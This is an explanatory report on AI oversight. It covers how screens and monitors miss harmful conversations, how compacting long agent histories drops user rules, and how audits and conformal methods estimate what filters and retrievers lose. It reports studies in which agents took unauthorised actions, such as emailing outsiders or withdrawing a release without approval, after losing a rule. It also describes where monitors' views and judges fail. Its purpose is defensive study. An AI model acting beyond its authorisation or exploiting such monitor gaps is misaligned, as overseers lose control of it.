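A system can also escalate a small random share of the conversations that no screen flagged. This gives every conversation some chance of reaching the monitor, including those with kinds of harm that the developers didn't think to test for. The sample can also help them estimate how much the screen misses.

For isolated harmful conversations, random escalation adds little protection. In the earlier example, the screen leaves 900,000 conversations unflagged, five of them harmful. Escalating a random 1% of the 900,000 would give the monitor 9,000 more conversations to read, a 9% increase. On average, the monitor would catch one more harmful conversation for every 22 million conversations on the service.

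Random escalation is more useful against repeated misuse. In its 2025 card, OpenAI wrote that it expected anyone seeking serious biological harm to keep probing the model for weeks or months. A screen that misses one such conversation may miss the rest for the same reason, but random escalation doesn't depend on what the conversation contains. If an account had 100 harmful conversations and the screen missed them all, escalating 1% at random would give the monitor about a 60% chance of catching at least one. Escalating 5% would raise the chance to about 99%, but would also give the monitor 45% more to read.

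## What is lost when a long record is shortened

A screen determines which records a monitor reads, but a system can also shorten a record before a model reads it. An agent that works for hours produces more text than its context window can hold, so the software running it replaces the older text with a summary. A monitor may also receive only part of a record, such as the agent's latest message or its steps without the files they changed.

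### How compaction works

Developers call the replacement of an agent's earlier history *compaction*. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how it usually works:

1. The software tracks how many tokens the conversation takes up. Most coding agents start compaction when the context window is 90% to 95% full.
2. The software asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far.
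3. It discards the conversation and starts a new one, which contains the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the summary and a request to continue.
4. When the new conversation fills up, the software repeats the process. The second summary therefore draws on the first summary, not on the original conversation.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a search page to a website and tells it not to change the login code. Several hours later, the software condenses the conversation into a summary. If the summary omits which parts of the search page are finished, the agent can check the files, but the files won't show that the programmer told it not to change the login code. That instruction may exist only in the conversation, so once one summary omits it, later summaries will be written without it.

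### Steady scores, missing rules

Salle and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks of long tasks. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a research paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from the documentation and a copy it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model.

The team varied the history length that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted its history about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest setting, all three averaged two or fewer compactions per run. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely produced enough text to trigger compaction.

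Frequent compaction made little difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest token setting and about 0.60 at settings of 260,000 tokens or more. These comparisons are rough because the team used only a few tasks from each benchmark and ran each task twice per setting.

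The summaries were much worse at preserving the rules. ProgramBench gives the agent three: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to list constraints that should persist.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of three | Summaries missing all three |
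|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Part of the rise in lost rules from the first summary to the thirtieth probably reflects which models produced the later summaries. Opus 4.6 kept the most rules and compacted less often than the two GPT models, so the later averages come mainly from the GPT models. The counts are more likely to understate the loss than to exaggerate it. An AI judge counted the rules, and one of the researchers checked 110 summaries. In 16 of their 21 disagreements, the judge had marked a rule as present that the researcher considered missing.

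In recorded coding sessions with real users, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and limits on the agent about six times as often as requirements for what to build. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions and identified 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second AI judge. It dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change or do.

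Benchmark scores can miss this loss because they mostly measure the finished product. The three benchmarks also set a fixed goal, have no user adding instructions along the way, and let the agent keep its work in files. Salle and colleagues therefore call them "compaction-friendly".

### Losses over repeated rounds

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured how quickly rules disappear when a model summarises its own summaries. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 halve each of 20 configuration files, which contain standing instructions for coding agents, five times in a row. The prompt told the model to keep every safety rule word for word, but only 53% of the rules remained after one round and 10% after five.

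If every round had kept 53% of the remaining rules, only about 4% would have lasted five rounds (0.53⁵). Rules that survived the first round were therefore more likely to survive the later ones, perhaps because they were more prominent.

This test is harsher than ordinary compaction in some ways. It halves a text five times, which leaves about 3% of the original length. The researchers also cut any summary that ran over its limit before they counted the rules, which could have removed rules near the end. The result shows that a direct instruction to keep the rules is not enough under these conditions, but the 10% figure does not predict how a typical agent would perform.

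### From a lost rule to a broken one

Losing a rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it. The ProgramBench results cannot show whether this happens, because the agents that cheated were already cheating before the first compaction.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the connection directly, using nine rules and seven models. In one scenario, an agent with a rule against emailing anyone outside the company works through a series of routine tasks, then gets a request to email an outside lawyer.

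| What the agent had in its context | Runs in which it broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, including the rule | 0% |
| Summary of the conversation | 30% |
| Full conversation, with no rule at any point | 47% |

Violation rates after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. To check whether missing rules explained the violations, Chen had three AI judges examine the summaries from 81 runs. The agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs whose summaries kept it, and in 40% of the 63 whose summaries lost it. The overall violation rate was therefore about 31% (63/81 × 0.40).

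A single judge classified the 63 summaries as missing the rule, so a few of them may have kept it. But a separate test with GLM-5.1 supports the same conclusion. The model never broke the rule when it had the full conversation. It broke the rule in 60% of runs with a summary that omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

How often agents broke company rules depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. Three agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs when they worked from GLM-5.1's summaries, and in 33% to 93% when they worked from DeepSeek's. GLM-5.1 had looked safe when it wrote its own summaries, but it broke the rules in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company could therefore make its agent less safe by changing only the model that writes its summaries.

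Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, by only 6 points. A model that loses a rule falls back on its default behaviour, and models often follow general norms by default. A safety test that covers only those norms will therefore miss most of the violations that compaction causes.

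The 30% figure depends on how short the summaries are. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. If each round of compaction can still lose the rule, longer summaries only delay the problem. In another of Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, separated the effect of shortening a history from the effect of losing its rules. Their agents did legitimate jobs in a simulated workplace. In one, the agent had to prepare to withdraw a faulty software release but wait for the release owner's approval before doing so. Partway through, a tool that could withdraw the release became available. The team compared three versions of the agent's history, with 100 runs of each:

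| Agent's history | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Full | 0% |
| Shortened, rules kept | 0% |
| Shortened, rules omitted | 87% |

Shortening the history did no measurable harm as long as the rules stayed in it. The 87% violation rate comes from tests in which the researchers deliberately removed the rules, put the agents under time pressure and used four settings that had already produced many violations. It therefore does not estimate how often compaction leads to violations. Across ten settings, the rate without the rules was 62%.

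In a larger experiment, run with and without time pressure, agents whose rules were missing broke them only when a tool allowed the forbidden action. The violation rate was 55% with such a tool and zero without one. When the rules were intact and the tool was available, the rate was still 9%, so an agent does not always follow a rule in its context.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

The most direct fix is to store the rules separately and add them back, word for word, after every compaction. Chen calls this *constraint pinning*. It reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens to the context. Giving the agents the full rules again also cut violations from 62% to 0% in the ten settings that Ying and colleagues tested.

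Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague, when the rule was pinned, compared with 90% when it was in the full conversation. They also followed the relevant rule when Chen pinned it among 15 unrelated ones.

A rule in the system prompt is already protected from compaction if the software keeps that prompt intact. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, but it raised violations by 33 to 50 points when the rule came from a user's message, a memory entry or a tool's output. Developers can put the rules they know in advance into the system prompt, but an instruction the user gives halfway through a task has to be stored separately.

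Saving the whole conversation to a file is probably a weaker fix. Salle and colleagues tried this and put the file's location in the summary. Task scores did not improve, though they do not show whether the file helped agents follow their rules. An agent could look up a missing rule in the file, but nothing in the summary would prompt it to.

Pinning works only for rules that the software can identify and quote. Chen's scenarios each had one clear rule, while a long conversation may mix rules with questions, suggestions and facts. Zerhoudi and colleagues automated the sorting:

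1. A classifier labels each line of the agent's instructions before compaction.
2. The system keeps safety rules and step-by-step procedures in full and shortens or removes the rest.
3. A final check looks for every labelled rule in the result. If the rules do not fit within the limit, the system reports the result as unsafe.

The last step gives the system a warning that ordinary compaction lacks. Without this step, when files had too many rules and procedures to fit, the method silently dropped an average of 57% of the rules it should have kept.

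Over five rounds, the full method kept 96% of the rules, compared with 10% for Sonnet's summaries. However, the researchers counted only the rules that their classifier had labelled. The classifier is itself a first stage, so if it misses a rule, the final check cannot look for that rule, which could then disappear without lowering the 96%.

Safety rules are hardest to identify when they are written as statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". With an ordinary classification prompt, GPT-5.4 mini recognised every rule written as a command but only 62% of those written as statements. Asking the model whether removing the line could make some action unsafe raised the figure for statements to 90%, but made the model slightly worse at recognising the other forms.

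In a medical test with 200 cases, the method preserved the safety information in 95.5% of cases, compared with 81.0% for Sonnet's summaries. But keeping only the beginning of the text preserved it in 93.5%, which was not statistically different from the method's result. The position of the rules in a document can therefore matter almost as much as how carefully the system sorts them.

Compaction can also affect monitors. If a monitor reads only the agent's shortened history, the email to the outside lawyer may look like an ordinary request because the rule against it is no longer there.

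### What a monitor reads and what it judges

A monitor may receive only part of a record even when the full record still exists. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls this part the monitor's *view*. A monitor can miss harm because its view leaves out the evidence, or because it judges the wrong thing in the text it has.

The benchmark has about 6,200 records of agents at work and covers two kinds of misuse. In one, a user splits a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. In the other, the agent follows a harmful instruction in a tool's output. The table shows how often a monitor scored a harmful record above a harmless one (50% is chance).

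| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split-up requests | Instructions in tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | The agent's action | 90.4% | 92.1% |
| User messages and tool outputs | Whether there is a harmful goal | 94.5% | 51.1% |
| Full record so far | The combined intent of the messages | 96.0% | 52.1% |
| Full record so far | The agent's current action | 95.2% | 98.5% |
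| Quotations that another model picks from the record | The quotations | 95.3% | 99.0% |

The two monitors with the full record had the same information, but the one that judged messages did little better than chance on instructions in tool outputs. The benchmark's design explains much of this. The harmless records contain the same harmful instructions as the harmful records, so the incoming messages are equally alarming and only the agent's response differs. An operator who wants a warning about every such instruction, even one that the agent ignores, might still prefer a monitor that judges messages.

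Monitors also missed more harmful records when they read only the current message. The team set each monitor to flag no more than 10% of harmless records. Among monitors that judged actions, the one that read only the current message caught 78% of the harmful records with split-up requests, while the one that read the full record caught 94%. For harmful records with instructions in tool outputs, they caught 82% and nearly 100%, respectively.

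A monitor's first flag also has to come at the right time. Pramod and colleagues checked whether it came after the agent's first harmful step but no later than the step that completed the harm. The action monitor with the full record met this standard for 95% of the harmful records with instructions in tool outputs, but for only 43% of those with split-up requests. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. These results may overstate how well the monitors perform, because the same model, Gemma 4, wrote the agents' side of the records and acted as the monitor.

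### Compressing a record around its risks

In a long record, the evidence of harm may be spread over many passages. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a record with exaggerated product claims, misleading advertising and a plan to reach consumers. Each passage looks acceptable alone, but the combination is unsafe.

Some monitors handle long records by keeping a short memory that they update as the agent works. They have to select what to keep before they read the later steps, so an early clue may be gone by the time a later step shows why it matters. Repeated compaction is risky for the same reason.

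In TRACE, a model called the *compressor* reads the whole record once it is complete. The compressor is trained to produce 16 lists of numbers that capture signs of danger from different parts of the record. A second model, the *reader*, uses these numbers and the original record to judge whether the record is safe. The numbers highlight signs of danger in the text but do not replace it, as a summary would.

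With the model Qwen3-8B, TRACE judged 91.6% of records correctly on one benchmark, compared with 83.1% for MAGE, a monitor with a running memory. On two other benchmarks, it led MAGE by only about one percentage point. Across all models and benchmarks, its largest lead over strong alternatives was 12.6 points.

TRACE's advantage over MAGE was clearer on longer texts. As texts grew to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's score on a safety benchmark fell from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%. Many agent records are far longer than that, so it is uncertain whether the advantage would hold for them.

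When Hong and colleagues removed the compressed version, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 93.4% to 47.9%. This drop overstates how much the compression adds, because the reader model had almost no training apart from learning to use the compressed version. A model with ordinary training on the original records alone reached 92.4%.

TRACE does not save reading time, because both models process the whole record. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that the compressed version is harder to audit because people cannot read it. If TRACE misses a harmful record, an investigator cannot simply check whether the compressor kept the relevant clue.

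### Checking what the agent changed

Even a complete record of the agent's steps can lack evidence of harm. Suppose an agent emails a presentation to a group called "Project team", as the user asked. The steps look routine, but the group includes someone outside the company. A judge could find this out only by looking up the group's members.

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) tested the value of such checks in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*. One AI judge read the agent's steps and its final message. Another could not see these but could inspect the *state* of the environment, such as files and browser data, without changing anything. The table shows how many confirmed harms they found in two test environments for file and browser tasks, and in OS-Harm, a benchmark of general computer use.

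| Judge | File and browser tasks, 66 harms | OS-Harm, 61 harms |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 53% | 67% |
| State only | 91% | 64% |
| Harm reported by at least one of the two | 94% | 77% |

The state judge did much better on the file and browser tasks but slightly worse on OS-Harm. How the researchers established the right answers may explain part of this difference. For the file and browser tasks, they confirmed harm by inspecting the environment, which favours a judge that does the same. For OS-Harm, human annotators labelled the runs from the agents' steps.

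The two judges missed different kinds of harm. In 27 of its 31 misses on the file and browser tasks, the steps judge justified the agent's actions, for example as authorised, instructed or routine. The state judge missed cases in which the agent obeyed a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged. It also missed a deletion because, without a copy of the environment from before the task, it could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

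A single judge given both kinds of evidence missed more harms than the state judge did. On OS-Harm, it used its tools to inspect the environment about half as often, 12.6 times per run compared with 24.1. It may have relied on the agent's own account instead of checking further.

Using two separate judges increases false alarms. On 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the steps judge raised 6 and the state judge raised 14, so counting an alarm from either would produce 14 to 20 false alarms. Inspecting the environment is also slow, and it cost about 4 to 51 cents per OS-Harm run, depending on the model. Setia and colleagues recommend this inspection for finding gaps in safety tests, not for monitoring agents as they work.

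Evidence can also come from the operating system. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions and the low-level requests the agents' programs made, such as to open a file or send data over a network. Detectors that used both the session records and these requests generally did better than those that used only one.

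### Telling noise from evidence

Pramod and colleagues cite earlier work which found that monitors often do better with less information. Their own monitor that judged selected quotations was about as accurate as the one that judged actions in the full record, which suggests that much of the text in those records was unnecessary. The effect of shortening a record depends on whether the removed text was noise or evidence.

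One test of a summary is whether a monitor can still tell a harmful record from a harmless one. Suppose one agent waits for approval before it withdraws a software release and another does not. If both summaries read only "withdrew the faulty release", no monitor can tell the two agents apart from them. If the summaries leave out only the list of files each agent opened, they still show which agent waited for approval, and they may be easier to judge than the full records.

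A monitor's average score does not show whether shortening a record removed evidence or irrelevant text. Suppose a shorter view helps a monitor catch eight harmful records it used to miss, but makes it miss three it used to catch. The monitor catches five more records overall, but the shorter view may have removed the evidence from those three. To check, a tester could restore the missing passage to each of the three and remove an equally long passage unrelated to the harm. If the monitor then catches the record, the original cut probably removed evidence. If it still misses the record, the missing passage was probably not the cause.

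## How to measure what was filtered out

Restoring a missing passage is a good test when someone knows which passage is missing. In a live system, usually nobody does, and the overall success rate doesn't show whether failures come from the retriever or the model. With *b* = 0, a system with *R* = 0.85 and *a* = 0.95 succeeds on 80.75% of requests, and so does one with *R* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.85, even though the first needs a better retriever and the second needs a better model.

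Checking the final answers more carefully does not solve the problem. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, divide the failures among an agent's accepted answers into two groups:

all failures = visibly wrong answers + answers that look right but rest on a failed earlier step

Suppose the company's assistant gives 1,000 answers about refunds. Thirty are visibly wrong. Another 50 look fine, but the assistant took the date from the returns tool because it never received the refund tool. A check that caught every visible error would measure a 3% failure rate instead of the actual 8%.

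### Log and score each stage

If a team has requests with known right items, it can measure each stage directly:

1. For each request, record which version of the catalogue the system searched and which items a rule excluded before scoring.
2. Record the score and rank of every remaining item, including those below the cutoff.
3. Record the candidate set after any reranking or shortening, and what the downstream model chose.
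4. For each stage, calculate the share of the right items it received that it also passed on.

The first step matters because catalogues change. Partee and colleagues report that Arcade's public catalogue can change daily. The fix for a missing tool depends on whether the tool did not exist that day, a rule hid it, or it ranked sixth when the list held only five.

Ranks also show whether a longer shortlist would recover the missed tools. Approximate search leaves some items unscored, so the team has to rerun a sample of requests with exact search to rank those items.

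*Toollery* (2026) first tests whether a tool-selection system's top ten results include the needed tools, then whether a model picks the right ones from that list. It compares the result with how the model does when its prompt contains the whole library. One of its test sets has 3,396 requests to a car's voice assistant, each needing two or three of 220 tools. With a library this small, it is important to compare recall with chance, as Repantis and colleagues do with Bits-over-Random.

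### Put the right item back

Stage-by-stage recall shows how often the right item goes missing, but not how many failures this causes. A reinsertion test measures that:

1. Collect the requests whose right item did not reach the downstream model.
2. Replace the lowest-ranked candidate with the right item, in a random position, and run the model again.
3. As a control, run the same requests with an irrelevant item inserted instead.

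Suppose 150 of 1,000 requests lack the right item. The model succeeds on 10 of them in the control runs and on 120 when it has the right item. Supplying the right item adds 110 successes, which raises the overall success rate by 11 percentage points. If the model succeeds on 95% of the other requests, the same rate would give about 142 successes on these 150. The shortfall suggests that items that are hard to retrieve are also harder to use, so improving the retriever would raise success by less than the success formula predicts.

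The test should change as little as possible. Zhang's agent did much better when it received exactly the functions it needed, but that test also removed all the wrong functions, which may account for part of the gain. When a task needs a chain of tools, as the refund does, and two of them are missing, putting back either one alone changes nothing, so the tester has to restore both.

### Run the strong model on a random sample

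The first two methods can measure misses only on requests whose right answers are already known. To find misses on other requests, a team can randomly sample requests or conversations before the first stage filters anything out, and give the strong model everything. People then check the cases where the strong model and the normal system disagree.

This works well when every request has a right answer. Suppose a team runs the strong model on 1,000 random requests with the whole tool catalogue, split into batches if it does not fit into one prompt. For 90 requests, the model prefers a tool that was not on the shortlist, and people confirm that 60 of those choices are better. The first stage then filtered out a better tool for about 6% of requests, plus any where the strong model also missed it.

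Random sampling works poorly for rare harms. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about one. A monitor that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations would raise about ten false alarms in the same sample.

Human judgements also limit what such a test can show. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, on searches for evidence in lawsuits, Grossman and Cormack (2021) expect that an expert who judged every document in a collection would score about 65% on both recall and precision (the share of selected documents that are relevant) when measured against a second expert's judgements. A system with a measured recall of 65% may therefore be about as good as a human expert. Grossman and Cormack also warn that knowing how the system classified a document can sway reviewers. A team can avoid this by mixing rejected and accepted items and not telling reviewers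 which is which.

### Audit the rejects

If people already review what the first stage lets through, sampling only the rejects gives more information for the same effort. In legal search, the share of rejected documents that are relevant is called *elusion*.

Suppose a screen rejected a million items, and reviewers found no misses in a random 3,000 of them. If a share *p* of the rejects are misses, the chance of drawing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1,000 misses remain among the million. But if the system caught 500 true cases, 1,000 misses would mean it had caught only 500 of 1,500, a recall of 33%.

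The table shows how many rejects the reviewers would have to read, without finding a single miss, to support a stronger statement.

| Rejects sampled, no misses found | Misses that may remain | Lowest recall, if the system caught 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 1,000 | 33% |
| 10,000 | about 300 | 63% |
| 30,000 | about 100 | 83% |
| 54,000 | about 55 | 90% |

Even a good system would often fail the last of these audits. If it missed only 20 cases, its recall would be 96%, but a sample of 54,000 would include at least one miss about two-thirds of the time.

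Rarer harms require a much larger audit. If the system had caught 50 cases instead of 500, the sample of 3,000 would show only that recall was at least 5%. To show that recall was about 90%, the reviewers would have to read nearly 400,000 of the million rejects and find no missed cases.

Lawyers have often settled for far smaller samples. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. For a million rejected documents, two percentage points is 20,000 documents. Grossman and Cormack object that people quote such margins as if they applied to recall, where the margin is several times larger. They think such a sample may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

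Repeating an audit until it passes makes it weaker still. Some legal teams stop their search if a sample of the unread documents contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they use the sample as training data, continue searching and test again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this favours stopping after a lucky sample. If 1,000 of a million unread documents are relevant, a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing none of them. If the searches between tests brought no improvement, a team that tested ten times would have a 40% chance of passing at least once.

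### Sampling near the threshold

An audit finds more misses if it concentrates on rejected items that scored just below the screen's threshold. Suppose the million rejects include 100 misses, 80 of them among the 50,000 items closest to the threshold. A uniform sample of 3,000 rejects would find 0.3 misses on average. A sample of 2,500 from those 50,000 items and 500 from the rest would find about four.

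To estimate the total number of misses, they have to weight the two groups differently. Each miss found near the threshold counts as 20, because the reviewers read one in 20 of those items, and each miss found elsewhere counts as 1,900.

However, the audit reveals very little about the other 950,000 items. If a sample of 500 of them contains no misses, there could still be up to 5,700 misses among them, far more than with the uniform sample. A screen can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer, as Majhi and colleagues' screen did with unfamiliar attacks, and sampling near the threshold would overlook such misses. This kind of sampling is better for finding examples to learn from than for proving that few misses remain.

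### The lawyers who thought they had 75%

People can badly misjudge a search even when they know the subject well. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), the best-known demonstration, studied lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The lawyers had almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, in an IBM keyword-search system called STAIRS. They said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each question.

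The two lawyers wrote 51 requests, and two paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for further searches until they stated in writing that they had what they needed. Blair and Maron then measured recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. The lawyers had found 20% of the relevant documents on average, and between 2.8% and 78.7% on individual requests.

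The lawyers had no reason to be suspicious, because 79% of the documents they received were relevant. They could judge precision from those documents, but not recall. They also couldn't remember enough of the 350,000 pages to notice that some documents were missing.

The missing documents often used unexpected words. The lawyers searched for an "accident", while people who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Some documents contained misspelled search terms, such as "guage". In one case, the researchers found four other names for a device called "trap correction", including "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They spent more than 40 hours on that search and stopped only because they ran out of time.

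To estimate recall, Blair and Maron had to check documents that the searches had not retrieved. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a uniform sample would have needed to be very large. They instead sampled from groups of unretrieved documents that they expected to contain a high proportion of relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them.

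This design could not detect relevant documents outside the chosen groups. Blair and Maron acknowledged that they might have found fewer than half of the missing documents, so the true recall was probably below 20%. The study covers one lawsuit and an old keyword system, so its figure does not apply to modern retrievers. It took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars, which shows how expensive a serious audit is.

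### Keywords before machine review

Legal teams later began to use trained classifiers to find relevant documents, a method called *predictive coding*. Many still ran a keyword search first so that the classifier had fewer documents to process. Lawyers disagreed about whether to count the relevant documents that the keyword search missed.

In a product liability lawsuit over its hip implants, Biomet used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million, removed duplicates to leave 2.5 million, and then applied predictive coding, according to Digital Discovery & e-Evidence (2013). The plaintiffs argued before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana that the keyword search was less accurate than predictive coding, and asked Biomet to run predictive coding on all 19.5 million documents. The judge ruled in April 2013 that Biomet did not have to start again, and summarised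 the ruling in a later order, *In re Biomet M2a Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation* (2013).

The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) objected that the court had based its decision on measurements of precision instead of recall. Backstop LLP's *Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013) argued that the keywords could have kept more than 80% of the relevant documents from the plaintiffs, although the court had considered the loss "modest".

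An audit can find few relevant documents among the rejects even when the filter has excluded a large share of all the relevant documents. The keywords excluded 15.6 million documents. If 1% of those were relevant, an audit would find only about one relevant document in every 100 rejects, but the keywords would have excluded 156,000 relevant documents. Whether that is a small share of the total depends on how many relevant documents the keywords kept.

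Grossman and Cormack accuse vendors of measuring only the classifier and ignoring what keywords remove before it and what human reviewers discard after it. In their example, the keywords keep 70% of the relevant documents, the classifier keeps 80% of those, and the reviewers keep 75% of the relevant documents that reach them. The whole process therefore finds 42% of the relevant documents, about half the classifier's 80%.

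### Items that nobody judged

Published recall figures can also omit misses, because few test collections label every relevant document. The builders of a large collection usually run several retrievers, pool their top results and have people judge only the pool. Scoring programs then count every unjudged document as irrelevant. This causes *pooling bias*, which favours retrievers similar to those that supplied the pool.

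Suppose ten documents are relevant to a request, but only six of them were in the judged pool. An old retriever finds five of those six. A new one finds three of the six and the other four, which nobody judged.

| Retriever | Recall according to the collection | True recall |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| New | 3 of 6 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

The collection ranks the two retrievers in the wrong order and makes the old one look much better than it is. Incomplete labels can also distort precision. In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) used BM25 to find misleading passages for a test, and note that some may be relevant despite having no label. Their precision figures are therefore slightly too low.

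Checking the new retriever's unjudged results for relevance corrects part of the comparison. Documents that every retriever ranks low remain unjudged, and evaluators can find the relevant ones among them only by sampling the rejected documents.

### Candidate sets with a guarantee

The methods so far estimate how much a first stage has lost. *Conformal* methods instead use past requests to set a threshold that limits future losses. For a tool assistant, the simplest version works like this:

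1. Collect 99 past requests and note the score that the retriever gave each one's right tool.
2. Sort these 99 scores from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the threshold.
3. For each new request, pass on every tool that scores at least this high, however many there are.

The right tool then reaches the candidate set with a probability of at least 90%, provided the new request is of the same kind as the old ones. In that case, the right tool's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it passes the threshold in the first 90. The guarantee holds even with a poor retriever, but the candidate lists have to be longer.

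Jenkins and Cardei applied this method to passages that support or contradict a claim. On VitaminC, a collection of claims based on Wikipedia revisions, they aimed to include a supporting passage 90% of the time. They succeeded for 92.1% of claims, with an average of 3.3 passages. With a weaker scoring model, they succeeded for 87.7%, with an average of 6.7 passages.

The guarantee holds only on average across requests. If 80% of requests are easy and always keep their right tool, the other 20% could lose it half the time and a 90% guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also covers only the step that the threshold controls. In a small trial of a full question-answering system, BM25 retrieved no supporting passage for 176 of 194 claims. Most of the claims were the model's remarks about missing context, so retrieval fails less often than this trial suggests. But as Jenkins and Cardei stress,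 no calibration can recover evidence that the retriever never supplied. Their system also did not abstain on any of the 142 claims for which it had no evidence either way.

The same limit applies when a system shortens a reranker's list. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Error Control of Candidate Set Pruning for Two-Stage Relevance Ranking*, cut lists of 1,000 passages to an average of 27, which made reranking about 37 times faster. The final ranking still met a chosen quality target in about 90% of trials. But the method can only choose from the 1,000 passages the retriever returned. If the target is higher than the retriever and reranker can reach, no pruning threshold will meet it, so the method lowers the target or the confidence level.

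*Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2024) sets separate limits for losses in retrieval and in ranking. It limits retrieval losses because a ranker cannot meet its own limit if too few relevant documents reach it. The paper's main method guarantees the retrieval limit with any number of calibration requests, but guarantees the ranking limit only as that number grows very large.

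### When the guarantee weakens

All these guarantees assume that past and future requests are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Jenkins and Cardei tested what happens when this assumption fails. When they set the threshold on FEVER, another collection of claims, and applied it to VitaminC, the results included a supporting passage for only 77.9% of claims, against a target of 90%. Even when they calibrated and tested on different parts of FEVER, the method fell up to 12.7 points short, apparently because claims about different Wikipedia pages behave differently.

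The effects of changing a catalogue are less predictable. Adding 1,000 maintenance tools doesn't change the refund tool's similarity score if the embedding model stays the same, so the refund tool still passes the threshold. But the candidate sets may grow, and if the software then cuts them to a fixed length, the guarantee no longer holds. If the new tools have short, vague descriptions, they may also score lower on the requests that need them than the right tools did in the calibration set, and the system will then miss them more often than the guarantee allows.

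Opoku and Banahene try to adapt by giving more weight to past runs that resemble the current one. They also calculate an *effective sample size*, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each past run. If 20 of 1,000 past runs share all the weight equally, the effective size is 20, and the threshold deserves little trust. This warning is useful, but it depends on the similarity measure capturing the change that matters.

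Calibrating a safety screen also requires conversations already known to be harmful. The guarantee covers only future harm of the same kind, so a new type of attack that the screen scores low can pass unnoticed.

### Whether a monitor's decision can be checked later

Many of these tests depend on records that a system may not keep. If a monitor cleared an agent's action and investigators later find harm, they need to know what the monitor read. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes scoring whether the stored evidence is enough to reconstruct such a decision. The design covers eight kinds of evidence, including the agent's actions, its permissions, the policy in force and what the monitor read. A claim's main score is the score of its weakest required part, so detailed action logs can't make up for a missing record of what the monitor read.

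The released software is simpler. It scores each of twelve items 1, 0.5 or 0 and takes the average. Four agent records scored between 0.458 and 0.833, and the highest score went to an artificial example. The average alone doesn't show what a record is missing. Two public records both scored 0.458, but one lacked any sign of who or what had judged the run, while the other lacked complete messages and tool calls.

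None of the records had enough information for a proper replay, in which a tester reruns a decision with one condition changed. With replay, a tester could run a reinsertion test on a monitor by restoring the steps missing from its view and checking whether its decision changes.

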